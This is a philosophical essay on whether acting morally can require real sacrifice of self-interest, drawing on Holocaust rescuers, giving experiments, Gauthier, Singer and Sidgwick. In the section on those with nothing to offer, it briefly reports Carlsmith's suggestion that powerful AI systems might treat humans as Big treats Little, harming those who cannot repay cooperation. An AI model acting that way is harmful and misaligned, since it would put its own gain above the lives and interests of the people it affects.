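Stoner objects that what makes something a good specimen of its kind need not be good for it. He borrows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's example of a skittish horse that is useless in war and so may enjoy a long, free life away from it. A canary in a mine serves its purpose by dying at the first trace of gas. Similarly, Marta may be worse off for being an excellent human being.

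Foot discussed people in Marta's position. She considered letters that opponents of the Nazis wrote while awaiting execution, and concluded that in one sense they had sacrificed their happiness but in another they had not, because they could not have been happy if they had saved themselves by going along with the Nazis. This seems right, but a person who would lose her happiness either way may still lose more by one choice than by the other.

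*Eudaimonism Without Virtue* (2026) raises a different objection. Just and courageous acts typically aim to produce or distribute benefits for some further end, so exercising these virtues can't be the ultimate end that justifies everything else. Marta is brave in order to keep the refugee alive. It would reverse the explanation to say that his life matters because saving it lets her be brave. This is a good objection to anyone who holds both that flourishing consists in virtue and that flourishing is the only ultimate justification for acting well. But someone can hold that the refugee's life matters in its own right and that courage also makes Marta's life better. Shaver, in *The Decline of Egoism*, defends a similar point against egoists, that an act is sometimes right because of some fact other than its being best for the agent.

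None of this will persuade Hume's knave, because he doesn't think virtue is good for him. Annas (2007), in *Virtue ethics and the charge of egoism*, replies that virtue ethics never claimed to start from an account of flourishing that its critics share. That is a fair defence of the theory, but someone who doubts that virtue would benefit him still needs other evidence that it would.

### What rescuers gained

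Badhwar (1993), in *Altruism Versus Self-Interest*, discusses people who did what Marta does, drawing on interviews with people who helped Jews in Nazi Europe. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 such rescuers, 54% of whom recalled a sense of extreme risk when they first helped. Most went on helping for between two and five years. Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial, had officially recognised nearly all of them. It honours rescuers only if it can verify that they expected no material or social reward.

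Badhwar argues that many of these people, who look like the clearest examples of sacrifice, were also acting in their own interest. Over 70% of the rescuers the Oliners studied said they took only minutes to decide to help the first time, and many rescuers felt they had no choice. Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self* similarly reports that most did not plan their first act of rescue, and describes rescue as an expression of a core self formed in childhood. On Badhwar's account, concern for other human beings was so central to these people that they had an interest in affirming it by acting on it. This helps explain why some tried to help even when they expected to fail. Magda Trocmé, who sheltered refugees in the French village of Le Chambon, said that she never closed her door to anyone who asked for help, and called this "a way of handling myself".

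In Badhwar's view, the rescuers wanted to be people who help others for the others' sake, so they could satisfy this interest only by caring about the refugees, not by using them to feel good about themselves. She limits her claim to rescuers who acted spontaneously and felt they had no choice. Others may have decided to help against their own judgement of what was good for them.

Many rescuers were glad afterwards. Irene, a slave labourer in a German army camp, had to become a major's mistress to keep him silent when he discovered she was hiding Jews. She later told interviewers that she felt very rich and "would not change anything". Most of the Oliners' rescuers also felt sufficiently rewarded, though a few were disappointed that the people they saved had forgotten them. Stoner lists a fourth kind of theory, on which a life goes well if the person living it endorses it in retrospect. On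 this theory, Irene's testimony is strong evidence that rescuing people was good for her.

But the interviewers could speak only to rescuers who had survived. Those whom the Nazis killed lost the most, and nobody could ask them whether helping had been worth it. Irene's words are also ambiguous. She may have meant that her own life had gone better, or that she had made a sacrifice she didn't regret because the lives she saved were worth it.

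Affirming one's character is also only one interest among several. If Marta turned the refugee away, she would betray something she cares about deeply. But she might recover from that, perhaps by hiding the next person who came, whereas she could not recover from being killed.

### Reasons to become someone who cares

Rescuers already cared about strangers, but David Schmidtz argued in "Reasons for Altruism" (1993) that people have self-interested reasons to come to care about others. Finlay, who cites him, says a purely self-interested life is a poor one because a person's own life is short and typically ends in decades of decline, so someone who cares about nothing else can expect small and diminishing rewards. A person who also cares about her grandchildren or her town has things to hope for that need not decline as she does. Finlay accepts this even though he thinks morality and self-interest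 usually require different acts.

However, a grandmother can have a full life without caring about refugees. Schmidtz (1997), in *Self-Interest*, argues that conflict between morality and self-interest is contingent, but admits that a gap may remain. Caring only about one's inner circle may be in one's self-interest, whereas morality requires at least some respect for outsiders. He can accept this gap because he doesn't base the duty to respect others on self-interest. But the gap matters for Marta because, if she has children, the advice to care about someone besides herself may give her a reason to keep the refugee out of the house.

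Stoner makes a more ambitious attempt, which he calls character egoism. He defines a person's virtues as the character traits that reliably promote success in the relationships and projects that are important to her, or that should be important to her for her own sake. He chooses relationships and projects because every leading theory of well-being gives some reason to value them. He cites a study by the psychologists Ed Diener and Martin Seligman in which all the very happy people had excellent social relationships. This finding is only a correlation, and cheerful people may find it easier to make friends, but few would deny that friends are good for us.

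Stoner distinguishes character egoism from ethical egoism, which applies to acts. An ethical egoist who visited a friend in hospital only for some later benefit would not be much of a friend, and so would miss the benefits of friendship. Caroline, in Stoner's example, visits to cheer up a friend she knows is sad. Asked why she is so kind, she says that she has tried it both ways and is happier being kind. Her own happiness is her reason for wanting to remain a kind person, but not her reason for the visit.

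A critic may say that Caroline isn't really kind, since she would give up kindness if it made her unhappy. Stoner replies that kindness could be systematically bad for her only if her psychology or circumstances were very unlike ours, and then it might not be a virtue for her. He compares that case to the Puppeteers, aliens in Larry Niven's science fiction who face danger voluntarily only when they are insane, and for whom courage doesn't seem to be a virtue.

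But circumstances can change without any aliens. In Marta's country, kindness to strangers now endangers the lives, families and projects of those who show it. If it does them more harm than good, character egoism implies that it is no longer a virtue there, yet this is where we admire it most. Stoner's best answer is to judge traits over the whole range of situations a person might expect to meet. He borrows a comparison from Rosalind Hursthouse, another philosopher of virtue, who likens the virtues to a healthy lifestyle. Jogging is a good bet for one's health, although some joggers damage their knees. Stoner grants that some villains thrive and some saints are miserable. On this answer, Marta's kindness was a good bet when she acquired it, and she was unlucky that the refugee knocked on her door.

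This is a version of the weak no-conflict claim, and it faces a problem case like Hume's knave. A person could be warm and loyal to friends, polite to strangers, and unwilling to take serious risks for anyone outside her circle. It is hard to see why her relationships and projects would go worse than Marta's, since in peacetime her friends may never notice that she wouldn't take such risks.

Finlay considers whether people could remove the conflict by changing what they care about. A fan of a losing baseball team would probably have a more rewarding life if he switched to a winning one. Perhaps a person could train herself to care so much about others that devoting herself to them became her most rewarding life. Finlay finds this coherent but unlikely. Other people's needs would determine how she lived, so it would be a coincidence if that life were also the best one for her, and in the worst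 case those needs would require her to use up everything she has at once. The training would also involve sacrifice, because she would first have to weaken her attachment to much that she now enjoys.

### Experiments on giving and happiness

Psychologists have tested whether giving makes people happier, mostly with small gifts. Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton began this line of research in *Spending Money on Others Promotes Happiness* (2008). They surveyed 632 Americans and found that those who spent more on gifts and charity were happier. Because happy people might be more generous to begin with, the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 46 people $5 or $20 in the morning and randomly assigned them to spend it that day on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on others were happier that evening. Whether they had $5 or $20 made no detectable difference.

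*Prosocial spending encourages happiness* describes a close replication with 133 people. The original analysis no longer showed a significant difference, but an additional analysis using a more direct measure of happiness found one. *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020) reports three larger experiments. In the first, participants bought a bag of treats either for themselves or for a sick child in hospital. In the other two, they recalled a time they had spent money on themselves or on someone else.

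| Experiment | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending $5 or $20 (2008) | 46 | Givers happier |
| Close replication | 133 | No significant difference on the original analysis; givers happier on a more direct measure |
| Buying treats | 712 | Givers happier |
| Recalling past spending | 1,950 | Givers not happier |
| Recalling past spending, with a more engaging task | 5,199 | Givers slightly happier |

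Other studies suggest that the effect is real but modest. Across 27 experiments with 4,045 participants, acts of kindness raised well-being by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. With that effect, a randomly chosen helper would be happier than a randomly chosen non-helper about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if helping made no difference. *Are Real-World Prosociality Programs Associated with Greater Psychological Well-Being* cites a later meta-analysis of 55 randomised studies with 16,425 people, which also found a small-to-medium effect.

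Many of these experiments were too small to be reliable. In *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments*, Proulx, Castaneto and colleagues (2025) found that only 19 of 71 experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers had committed to a plan before collecting data. Only about half of those 19 had enough participants to detect the expected effect. The sufficiently large experiments on spending money on others showed the most consistent gains. *The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable* covers all 15 published preregistered experiments on such spending. It also finds somewhat mixed results but concludes that the benefit is robust. Aknin, who worked on the original study, also co-wrote the 2025 review.

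It is less clear how far the effect extends across cultures. In *Prosocial Spending and Well-Being*, Aknin, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues found in survey data from 136 countries that people who spend money on others tend to be happier, and in experiments in Canada and Uganda that giving raised happiness. But Proulx and colleagues report that only 19% of all the experiments recruited people from outside rich Western countries, mostly in small samples with mixed results. In *Help others—be happy?*, people who spent money on others were 0.32 standard deviations happier (plausible range 0.02 to 0.62), and the gain was larger for people with a more individualist outlook.

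These results count against the idea that people enjoy only what they get for themselves, but they are much weaker evidence about sacrifice. The participants in 2008 gave away money that they had received from the researchers that morning, and those who bought treats for a child gave up some juice or chocolate. The researchers measured how people felt shortly afterwards, whereas self-interest concerns a whole life. To work out whether hiding the refugee is a good bet for Marta, we would need to know how much a rescue would add to her happiness over the following decades and how much a refusal would take away. We can't find this out by multiplying the pleasure of giving away $5. If giving $20 really brings no more pleasure than giving $5, the benefit to the giver may not grow with the size of the sacrifice, though 46 people are too few to settle that.

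Researchers also can't assign people at random to make large sacrifices. *Blood donation and subjective wellbeing* examines a somewhat more demanding gift, but it compares donors with non-donors who recalled a past kindness, and these groups may differ in other ways. The researchers randomised only whether donors received a message of thanks afterwards.

### When everything counts as self-interest

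The more a theory counts as part of a person's interest, the harder it is for her to act against her interest. If everything she cares about counts, nobody can make a sacrifice, and the claim that morality never requires one is trivially true.

Mark Overvold made this argument in "Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice" (1980). On his account, a person who makes a sacrifice also acts voluntarily and foresees the loss. Suppose that a person's interest is whatever she most wants, all things considered, when she knows the facts. Marta knows the risk and freely hides the refugee, so this is what she most wants. No alternative is better for her, so she makes no sacrifice, even if the police shoot her. Finlay adds that on such an account people could not rationally neglect their own interests either, although they plainly can.

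Desire theorists can reply by counting fewer desires. Overvold proposed to count only desires for things that can't happen unless the person exists at the time. Marta's wish that the refugee reach safety can come true after her death, so it doesn't count. This makes sacrifice possible again, but some desires pass the test when they shouldn't. Finlay notes that someone may want charities to have enough money, or may want to be the one who gives it to them. If Marta most wants to be the one who protects the refugee, that desire passes Overvold's test and may outweigh her desire to be safe, in which case protecting the refugee is still not a sacrifice.

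Finlay's own account does better here. For him, a person's life goes well when she pursues and achieves goals she cares about, and finds this rewarding. Hiding the refugee may be rewarding for Marta while it lasts, but if the police shoot her, she loses everything she would have found rewarding later. But Finlay has to accept that if the emperor Tiberius found abusing children more rewarding than anything else, abusing them was in his interest. Someone can deny this if they think that virtue is good for people whatever they care about.

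Putting virtue on the list brings back the same problem. Finlay warns that it lets people argue that acting morally is always best for us, whatever else we lose by it. The best reply is that virtue is one good among several, so hiding the refugee can be good for Marta in one way and bad for her overall. Badhwar, Schmidtz and Stoner all allow for this. Schmidtz says his notion of self-interest is not vacuous, since people sometimes do things that are not in their interest, such as giving in to social pressure. But accepting this reply means giving up the strong no-conflict claim, for the reason Badhwar gave against Long.

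Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, argued that a hungry person enjoys eating because he wants food. Similarly, Marta is pleased when the refugee reaches safety because she wanted him to be safe. If she had cared only about her own pleasure, his safety would not have pleased her. Helping therefore looks selfish partly because of another mistake, which is to infer from people's enjoyment of getting what they want that they were after the enjoyment.

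In-Mind's *Altruism* points out that we can often tell which of two things a person wanted even when she gets both, though an egoist may deny this. To find out whether a student is interested in a subject or only wants a better grade, we can see whether the interest lasts once the grade no longer depends on it. Likewise, we could offer Marta a pill that would make her believe she had saved the refugee even if she turned him away. If she wanted only the satisfaction of saving him, she should take it.

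Butler's point is about what benevolent people aim at, and it leaves open whether benevolence is good for them. He seems to have thought that it needs to be if they are to justify it to themselves. In a passage that Sanford (2021) quotes, he allows that when we "sit down in a cool hour", we can't justify any pursuit to ourselves unless we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least won't make us unhappy. This is consistent with his point about aims. The pleasures of helping may be a good reason to be glad that one is benevolent, even though only people who care about something other than those pleasures can have them.

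Some people who call themselves selfish seem to decide what they want first and find a selfish reason for it afterwards. In Read the Sequences' *Fake Selfishness*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a man who said he was purely selfish and urged Yudkowsky to be selfish too. Yudkowsky asked why a selfish man would want that, when he could gain more by encouraging others to be altruistic and then exploiting them. The man answered that selfish people see that it is in their interest to be productive and to leave his property alone. Yudkowsky replied that he already opposed laws that would infringe on the man's property, and had turned down better pay to do work that he expected to benefit many people, including this man. He then asked whether the man had started from selfishness and concluded that converting people was the most selfish thing he could do, or had wanted to convert people and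 then looked for a selfish reason. The man admitted that it might be the second.

Yudkowsky suspects that such people want to be kind and then justify it in selfish terms, so their philosophy has no effect on what they do. A defender can reply that people may find a good argument while looking for an excuse, and that kindness might really benefit them, whatever first led them to think so. But then they should be willing to refuse some possible act of kindness because it would leave them worse off. If they would never refuse one for that reason, their theory is as empty as the one Overvold criticised.

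One question Yudkowsky suggests to test this is whether you would rather stub your toe or have a stranger suffer horrible torture for fifty years, if you would never know about the torture. Someone who cares only about his own pleasure should choose the torture. Someone who thinks that virtue is part of his own good can say that choosing it would make him a worse person, and so worse off, even if he never found out. That answer is consistent, and it is plausible when the alternative is a stubbed toe, but it is harder to believe that he would be better off losing an arm.

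## Duties that cost more than they return

A cheat has reason to fear most of the people he deals with, since they can stop trading with him, warn others or take him to court. A hen in a cage can do none of these things, and neither can someone who will be born in 2200. If we have duties to them, we can't expect them to reward us for doing our duty or punish us for neglecting it.

### Those with nothing to offer

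The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about Gauthier, shows how much this can matter with a story about two men, Big and Little. Each can make one happy day for himself or two happy days for the other. Big can also burn Little alive, which would give Big three happy days. Big doesn't care what happens to Little, and nobody else is there.

| | Big | Little |
|---|---|---|
| Each looks after himself | 1 | 1 |
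| Each helps the other | 2 | 2 |
| Big kills Little | 3 | dead |

Big and Little both do better by helping each other than by each looking after himself. But Big does better still by killing Little. Under Gauthier's theory he has no reason not to, because he owes restraint only to people he gains by cooperating with.

Little's best offer is to spend all his time on Big while Big looks after himself. Big would then have three happy days, the same as he would get by killing Little, and Little would have none. If killing Little were worth slightly less than three happy days to Big, both men would do better under this bargain than if Big killed Little, though few people would call it fair.

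Repetition may keep Little alive. Suppose the two face the same choice every week, and that Big would have one happy day a week on his own if Little were dead. Killing Little gives Big 3 now and 1 in every later week, whereas helping each other gives him 2 every week. If δ is again the weight on the next round, Big does at least as well by cooperating when

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

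But this depends on what Little can produce. If he is too ill to do anything for Big, Big gets only 1 a week by sparing him. The left side of the condition falls to 1, and no weight below 1 satisfies it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a single meeting, in which Big will kill Little for 1.2 happy days if Little can offer only 1.1.

A defender of the weak no-conflict claim can reply that people are hardly ever alone with someone like Big. Police, relatives and kind strangers usually make killing too risky to be worth it. That is true in most places, but then Little's safety depends on whether someone powerful happens to care about him. Carlsmith adds that powerful AI systems might one day be to us what Big is to Little, and that we shouldn't expect them to become cooperative just because they are intelligent.

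Hume imagined a whole species in Little's position, rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought our humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing we wanted to take. Bloomfield, who quotes the passage in *Eudaimonia and Practical Rationality*, objects that people who lack kindness would then have no reason not to mistreat them.

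Farm animals are in this position now. Suppose that eggs from hens kept outdoors cost a household €100 a year more than eggs from caged hens. If the household has a duty to buy the outdoor eggs, fulfilling it leaves the household €100 a year worse off, and the hens can't repay it. Kant argued that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. This might give a farmer a selfish reason to be gentle, but it gives a much weaker one to a shopper who never sees the hens. Someone can deny that we have any duties to animals, but that moral claim needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from the duties being expensive.

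Self-interest could sustain a custom of protecting future people, but it gives people alive today no reason to start one. Suppose a town can store poisonous waste for €2 million in drums that will leak in 200 years, or for €10 million in drums that never will. Nobody now alive will suffer from the leak. But generations overlap, so each one could refuse to support its parents in old age unless they had protected their descendants. If everyone expected the next generation to enforce this rule, each generation would gain by paying for the better drums. However, it is also an equilibrium for every generation to buy the cheap drums and support its parents anyway, and the people alive today would be €8 million better off that way.

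Some people would gladly pay for the hens or the drums because they care about animals or descendants. Hooker concludes that some benevolence is good for most people but is not convinced that generalised benevolence is. Ivar Russøy Labukt is more optimistic. In *Why Be Moral?*, a collection edited by Himmelmann and Louden (2015), he argues that sympathy, conscience and the structure that moral projects give to a life provide egoistic reasons to be moral. In most cases, he thinks, these reasons support at least as much commitment to morality as most people show. But most people buy the cheap eggs, so his claim could be true even if morality requires much more than most people do. Labukt also admits that the egoistic argument doesn't apply to every person or circumstance.

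### Refusing to harm an innocent person

Other duties leave people worse off because someone powerful punishes them for doing what they ought to do. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a ruler who wants to destroy an honest man and orders a subject to give false evidence against him. If the subject refuses, the ruler will hang him. Kant thinks the subject may not be sure that he would refuse, but will admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to. In a modern police state, a lecturer who won't sign a statement against an innocent colleague may spend the next thirty years stoking boilers.

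This case differs from Marta's. She would have to take a risk to rescue someone, and many people would say she had no duty to. Far fewer think a person may help hang an innocent man to save himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that duties not to kill or lie never require people to inflict harm on themselves, but can require them to accept it.

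Philosophers disagree about whether the cost to the agent can ever justify breaking such a duty. In the encyclopedia's example of one possible view, intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong unless it saves at least 100 others, and your permission to save your own life weighs as much as a duty to save ten strangers. Saving your own life would then never justify a killing by itself, but it could reduce the number of people you would have to save, so that saving 90 would be enough if you were one of them.

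Others give the agent's own life more weight in special cases. If someone throws a heavy man off a cliff and he will crush you when he lands, many people think you may vaporise him with a ray gun, although he has done nothing wrong. But many of them think you may not stop a runaway trolley by throwing a bystander in front of it, since the bystander threatens nobody and you would be using his death as a means. Kant's witness seems closer to the second case, because he would save himself with a lie that destroys someone who is no threat to him.

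A defender of the strong no-conflict claim must say that the witness would be no better off alive than dead. Long said something similar about Solzhenitsyn's prisoner, and Badhwar's answer applies here too. The weak claim is easier to defend, because its defender can say that such choices are rare and that honesty is a good policy for someone who doesn't expect to face one. But a person who grows up in a police state should expect to face one, and the best policy for that person's own interests may be to denounce people when the police ask.

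Scheffler (1992), in *Human Morality*, is more hopeful about such conflicts. He accepts that they are real but denies that their extent is fixed. People with moral motives try to shape their own interests to avoid conflict with morality, and social institutions affect both how common these motives are and how often conflicts arise. Scheffler calls the relation between morality and self-interest one of potential congruence, and rejects both the view that they ultimately coincide and the view that they are diametrically opposed.

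The police state fits this account well. Independent courts and secure employment make it much less risky to tell the truth, so people who want fewer conflicts between duty and interest have a reason to support such institutions. The lecturer could also have left himself with less to lose, perhaps by saving money or choosing friends who would respect his refusal. But the witness in front of the ruler can't set up a court before he has to answer. People who campaign for independent courts in a police state also tend to be among the first it punishes, so bringing morality and self-interest together may itself require a sacrifice.

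### Singer's argument for aid

Most people in rich countries will never have to choose between a lie and the gallows. Peter Singer argued that they nevertheless face a demanding duty every day. When Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, took up the subject, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh. The estimated cost of keeping them alive for a year was £464 million, or about £52 each. Donors had given about £65 million in total. Singer's argument runs roughly as follows:

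1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money, and most of what they would give up is not of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give that money.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise. Singer supports the second with an example. If I walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, I ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though my clothes will get muddy and even if other people are standing around doing nothing. Singer also argues that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away, except when distance makes it harder to help.

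Singer also offers a more moderate version of the second premise, on which we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thinks even this version would change our way of life, because people spend a great deal on things such as fashionable clothes. In a later postscript, he accepts the philosopher John Arthur's criticism that someone could claim that fashionable clothes are morally significant without being obviously irrational. He therefore concludes that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to avoid, and he prefers the strong version, which requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it would relieve.

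The pond example can't support all of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that an argument for the strong version would have to start from a case in which saving the child meant losing something like both legs, and that it is far from obvious that anyone has a duty to make that sacrifice. The example does show that we sometimes ought to accept a small loss for a stranger who will never repay us. Even this is awkward for the strong no-conflict claim, although the rescuer will probably earn some gratitude.

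Critics also doubt that giving to charity is enough like saving the child. Suppose you pass the pond on your way to make a donation that will save two lives, but only if you make it at once. If the two duties were of the same kind, you should walk on, since two lives are more than one. Many people think you should stop, and infer that we have a special duty of rescue in emergencies, stronger than the general duty to help. This may well be right, but even a weaker duty to help can be expensive when so many people need help.

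The third premise is partly empirical. When critics say that food aid merely postpones famine until the population has grown further, Singer answers that people should then pay for whatever prevents famine more effectively, which assumes that something does. A person who honestly can't find any effective way to help has no duty under this argument, though it is hard to keep claiming this for long.

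Singer says that a philosopher who gives up some luxuries can find compensation in living more in line with his beliefs, but he doesn't claim that giving on this scale is good for the giver. Finlay notes that Singer conceded, in a later book on ethics and self-interest, that he had not removed the conflict between them.

### From the morally best act to the morally required one

Many people reply to Singer that large gifts are supererogatory, meaning morally good but beyond what duty requires. Singer allows that some acts may be supererogatory, but denies that giving to famine relief is one of them. Finlay argues more generally that we morally ought to do whatever is morally best. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, many people gave a few hundred dollars and felt that they had done the right thing. They would probably agree that selling a house and giving hundreds of thousands of dollars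 would have been morally better. But in other matters, we normally ought to do what is best. If I-94 is the best road to Chicago, you ought to take it. Finlay concludes that if selling your house is the morally best thing you can do, you morally ought to sell it.

The example of the road doesn't quite support this. When a driver calls a road the best, she has usually taken the tolls and petrol into account. If the fastest road had a toll of $5,000, nobody would infer from its speed that a driver ought to take it. Since Finlay thinks morality concerns only the interests of others, "morally best" is closer to "fastest" than to "best". Finlay partly accepts this, because he says that what is morally best may not be what one ought to do prudentially or rationally. This makes his conclusion easier to believe but less important, since a person can agree that she morally ought to sell her house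 and still ask whether she ought to do it.

Finlay also cites as evidence what unusually generous people say. Zell Kravinsky, who gave away millions of dollars and donated a kidney to a stranger, said he couldn't call his own children's lives more valuable than any others. Such people generally think they ought to do what they do. Finlay suspects that people who disagree are deceiving themselves, because they want to be in good standing with morality without giving up much.

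That suspicion is probably right about some people, but generous people can be mistaken too. J. O. Urmson, whose "Saints and Heroes" (1958) started the modern discussion of supererogation, thought that a hero who says he only did his duty may be wrong. Hull, in *Finlay's Radical Altruism*, adds that people can admire Kravinsky without sharing his view of duty. Finlay says he wants to capture what people ordinarily mean by morality, so it is odd for him to rely on a small minority against everyone else.

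Hull also argues that a morality concerned only with others is incoherent. Suppose two people live on one shared pie a day. If each must put the other first, each must give the other nearly the whole pie, which is impossible. It would be simpler for each to weigh both people's interests equally and cut the pie in half. Equal weighing is sensible, but putting the other first isn't contradictory. It gives the two people different aims, so they will waste time insisting that the other eat first, much as two egoists would waste time fighting over the pie.

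Hull's more important objection is that Finlay conflates the claim that whatever is morally good ought to happen with the claim that I in particular ought to bring it about. Society as a whole should have helped the victims of the tsunami, but each member may have owed only a share. If recovery cost $15 billion and all 6.5 billion people then alive had split it equally, each would have paid $2.31. Hull would adjust this for what people could afford. On this view, giving more than a fair share is supererogatory, meaning that it goes beyond duty.

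A fair share may be a reasonable limit on what people owe when everyone pays, but a poor one when some don't. Singer had already considered a similar argument, that if £5 from each person would be enough for the Bengali refugees, then nobody owes more than £5. He replied that this holds only if the others give their £5, and they don't. Suppose you and another bystander can save a life for a total of $20, and the other refuses to contribute. If you owe only your fair share, you may refuse to pay the full $20 and let the person die, which is hard to accept.

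Finlay softens the duty by distinguishing what morality requires from how much of it our neighbours can reasonably demand. Since nearly everyone falls short, nobody is in a position to blame a person who gave hundreds of dollars when she could have given hundreds of thousands. But on Finlay's view she has still failed to do what she morally ought to do, and doing it would have left her much worse off.

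The appeal to the supererogatory is most convincing when the sacrifice is very large. Davis (2024) calls it supererogatory to give up something priceless of one's own for something priceless to someone else. This seems right about Marta and the soldier who covers a grenade. A defender of the strong no-conflict claim might welcome this view, because if every large sacrifice is supererogatory, duty never requires one. But the appeal doesn't help with Kant's witness, because refusing to have an innocent man hanged is a duty. It also doesn't cover muddy clothes or a modest donation, where the loss is small but the duty is hard to deny.

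### How much people may keep

Philosophers who think that Singer and Finlay ask too much still have to say how much morality requires. Liam Murphy, quoted in Case's *Rethinking Demandingness*, writes that the most extreme demands "strike just about everyone as absurd". Ord (2014) takes nearly the opposite view in *Global poverty and the demands of morality*. He thinks theories such as Singer's are right to make strong demands on behalf of the poor, and that any plausible theory must do the same.

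In an earlier book, from 1982, Scheffler proposed letting each person give his own good more weight than other people's, perhaps up to ten times as much. He argued that people can view the world impartially but also have a personal point of view, from which their own lives and projects matter more to them than other people's do, and that an adequate morality should reflect this.

How much a person must give depends heavily on how much more weight she may put on her own good than on a stranger's. Suppose someone earns €40,000 a year and can give to any number of people who live on €1,000. Suppose also that the benefit of an extra euro is inversely proportional to income, so that it is worth 40 times as much to a recipient as to the giver. If the giver may count her own good M times as heavily as a stranger's, she must keep giving until her income is M times the recipients'.

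| Weight on the giver's own good | Income at which she may stop | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra weight) | €1,000 | €39,000 |
| 2 | €2,000 | €38,000 |
| 10 | €10,000 | €30,000 |
| 36 | €36,000 | €4,000 |
| 40 or more | €40,000 | nothing |

So even a weight of ten requires her to give away three quarters of her income. People who find this too much can choose a larger weight, but that may excuse someone from helping when help seems plainly due. The encyclopedia reports a worry that no single weight gives acceptable answers in every case. One proposal is to let the weight grow with the size of the loss, so that a headache gets a small weight and the loss of a leg gets a large one.

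The same problem arises over time. A person who rescues a child from one pond may find another pond behind it, and then hundreds more, until she has no time for anything else. It seems better to hold that the more she has already given, the more good a further sacrifice must do before it becomes a duty. If morality instead set a fixed limit on her lifetime sacrifice, then once she reached that limit she could let the next child drown, even if the rescue would cost her only one dollar. The rising threshold leaves her some life of her own, but she may still have to give up much of it.

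Scheffler's proposal also needs a separate duty not to harm. If I may let two strangers die to save myself, and there is no important difference between killing people and letting them die, then I may also kill two strangers to save myself. To rule this out, a moral theory must forbid killing on other grounds. That prohibition protects Little from Big, but someone can also die because he obeys it, as Kant's witness might die because he refuses to bear false witness. A view that makes the duty to help less demanding may therefore leave duties not to harm as demanding as before.

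William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord try to avoid the dispute in *Giving isn't demanding* (2018). They defend only what they call the very weak principle of sacrifice, that most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least a tenth of their income to help others effectively. They argue that this isn't demanding at all, so the usual objection doesn't apply.

On the assumptions behind the table, they have a good case. A gift of €4,000 reduces the giver's income by a tenth but could double the incomes of four people, and their total benefit would be about 26 times her loss. But she would still lose money that matters to her. Over forty years she would give €160,000, which she might have used to buy a larger home or retire early. If she enjoys giving enough, she may be better off overall, but the experiments with small gifts don't show that most people would be. Giving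 a tenth is also harder for someone with debts and children than for a millionaire. The argument shows that people can do a great deal of good at little cost, and that they often exaggerate the conflict. It doesn't settle whether they owe more than a tenth.

In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf questioned whether we should want to do everything morality recommends. A moral saint is someone whose every act is as morally good as possible. A person who spends all her free time feeding the hungry has none left for learning the oboe or reading novels, and Wolf thought this life lacks things worth having. Wolf asks what sort of interests it would be good for a person to have, and she allows that some people might be happiest as saints. Her argument is therefore, as Finlay points out, mostly not an appeal to the saint's self-interest. It gives us a reason not to aim at moral perfection, but it doesn't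 show that the hungry have a weaker claim on us. If she is right, morality can conflict with music and literature as well as with self-interest.

### Reforms that cost the powerful something

A rich person who gives away a tenth of her income usually keeps her place in society. In *Winners Take All* (2018), the journalist Anand Giridharadas complains that wealthy people who want to improve the world prefer changes that let them keep their place. They pay for schools and training programmes, but rarely campaign for higher taxes on themselves or stronger unions for their workers. He argues that insisting on win-win solutions rules out reforms that would help many people by taking something from the powerful, and lets the people with most to lose decide which reforms deserve attention.

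People who expect to lose from a reform will fight it, and the powerful often win. If a reform's gains exceed its losses, the people who gain can compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Parliament's 1833 act abolishing slavery in most of the British Empire, for example, granted slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The owners had many allies in Parliament, and without the money the reform might have failed or come much later.

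Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 compensated slave owners at taxpayers' expense, but the roughly 800,000 people it freed received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners until 1838. The owners did better than justice required, since they had no right to own anyone. The abolitionists may have been wise to accept the bargain, but each owner had a duty to free his slaves without payment, which would have cost most owners a large part of their wealth. Anyone who considered only reforms that leave every party at least as well off as before would have overlooked that duty. It makes sense to look for such a reform first, so long as people don't treat the lack of one as a reason to do nothing.

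### Sidgwick's dualism

Henry Sidgwick ended *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) without an answer to what a person should do if duty and self-interest conflict. He thought it was reasonable to do one's duty even when it meant sacrificing one's own happiness, and no less reasonable to put one's own happiness first. If people were reliably rewarded for doing their duty and punished for neglecting it, as a just God might ensure, following either principle would lead to the same acts. According to Bloomfield, Sidgwick wanted such rewards and punishments to exist and thought practical reason required them, but had no intuition that they did exist. This left him with what he called a dualism of practical reason.

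Bloomfield finds this result so strange that he wonders why Sidgwick didn't take it as a sign that his method had gone wrong. It is like learning that the most rational thing to do is both to take an umbrella and to leave it at home. Bloomfield's solution is to begin, as the ancient Greeks did, with a conception of happiness that doesn't separate it from morality. But this removes the dualism completely only if acting wrongly always takes away more of a person's happiness than it adds, and Badhwar denied that it does.

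Sidgwick's position is less paradoxical if we state it more cautiously. If each principle identifies what we have most reason to do, the two contradict each other whenever they support different acts. But perhaps each identifies only an act that we have enough reason to do. The principles could then support different acts without contradiction, though they would not rank those acts.

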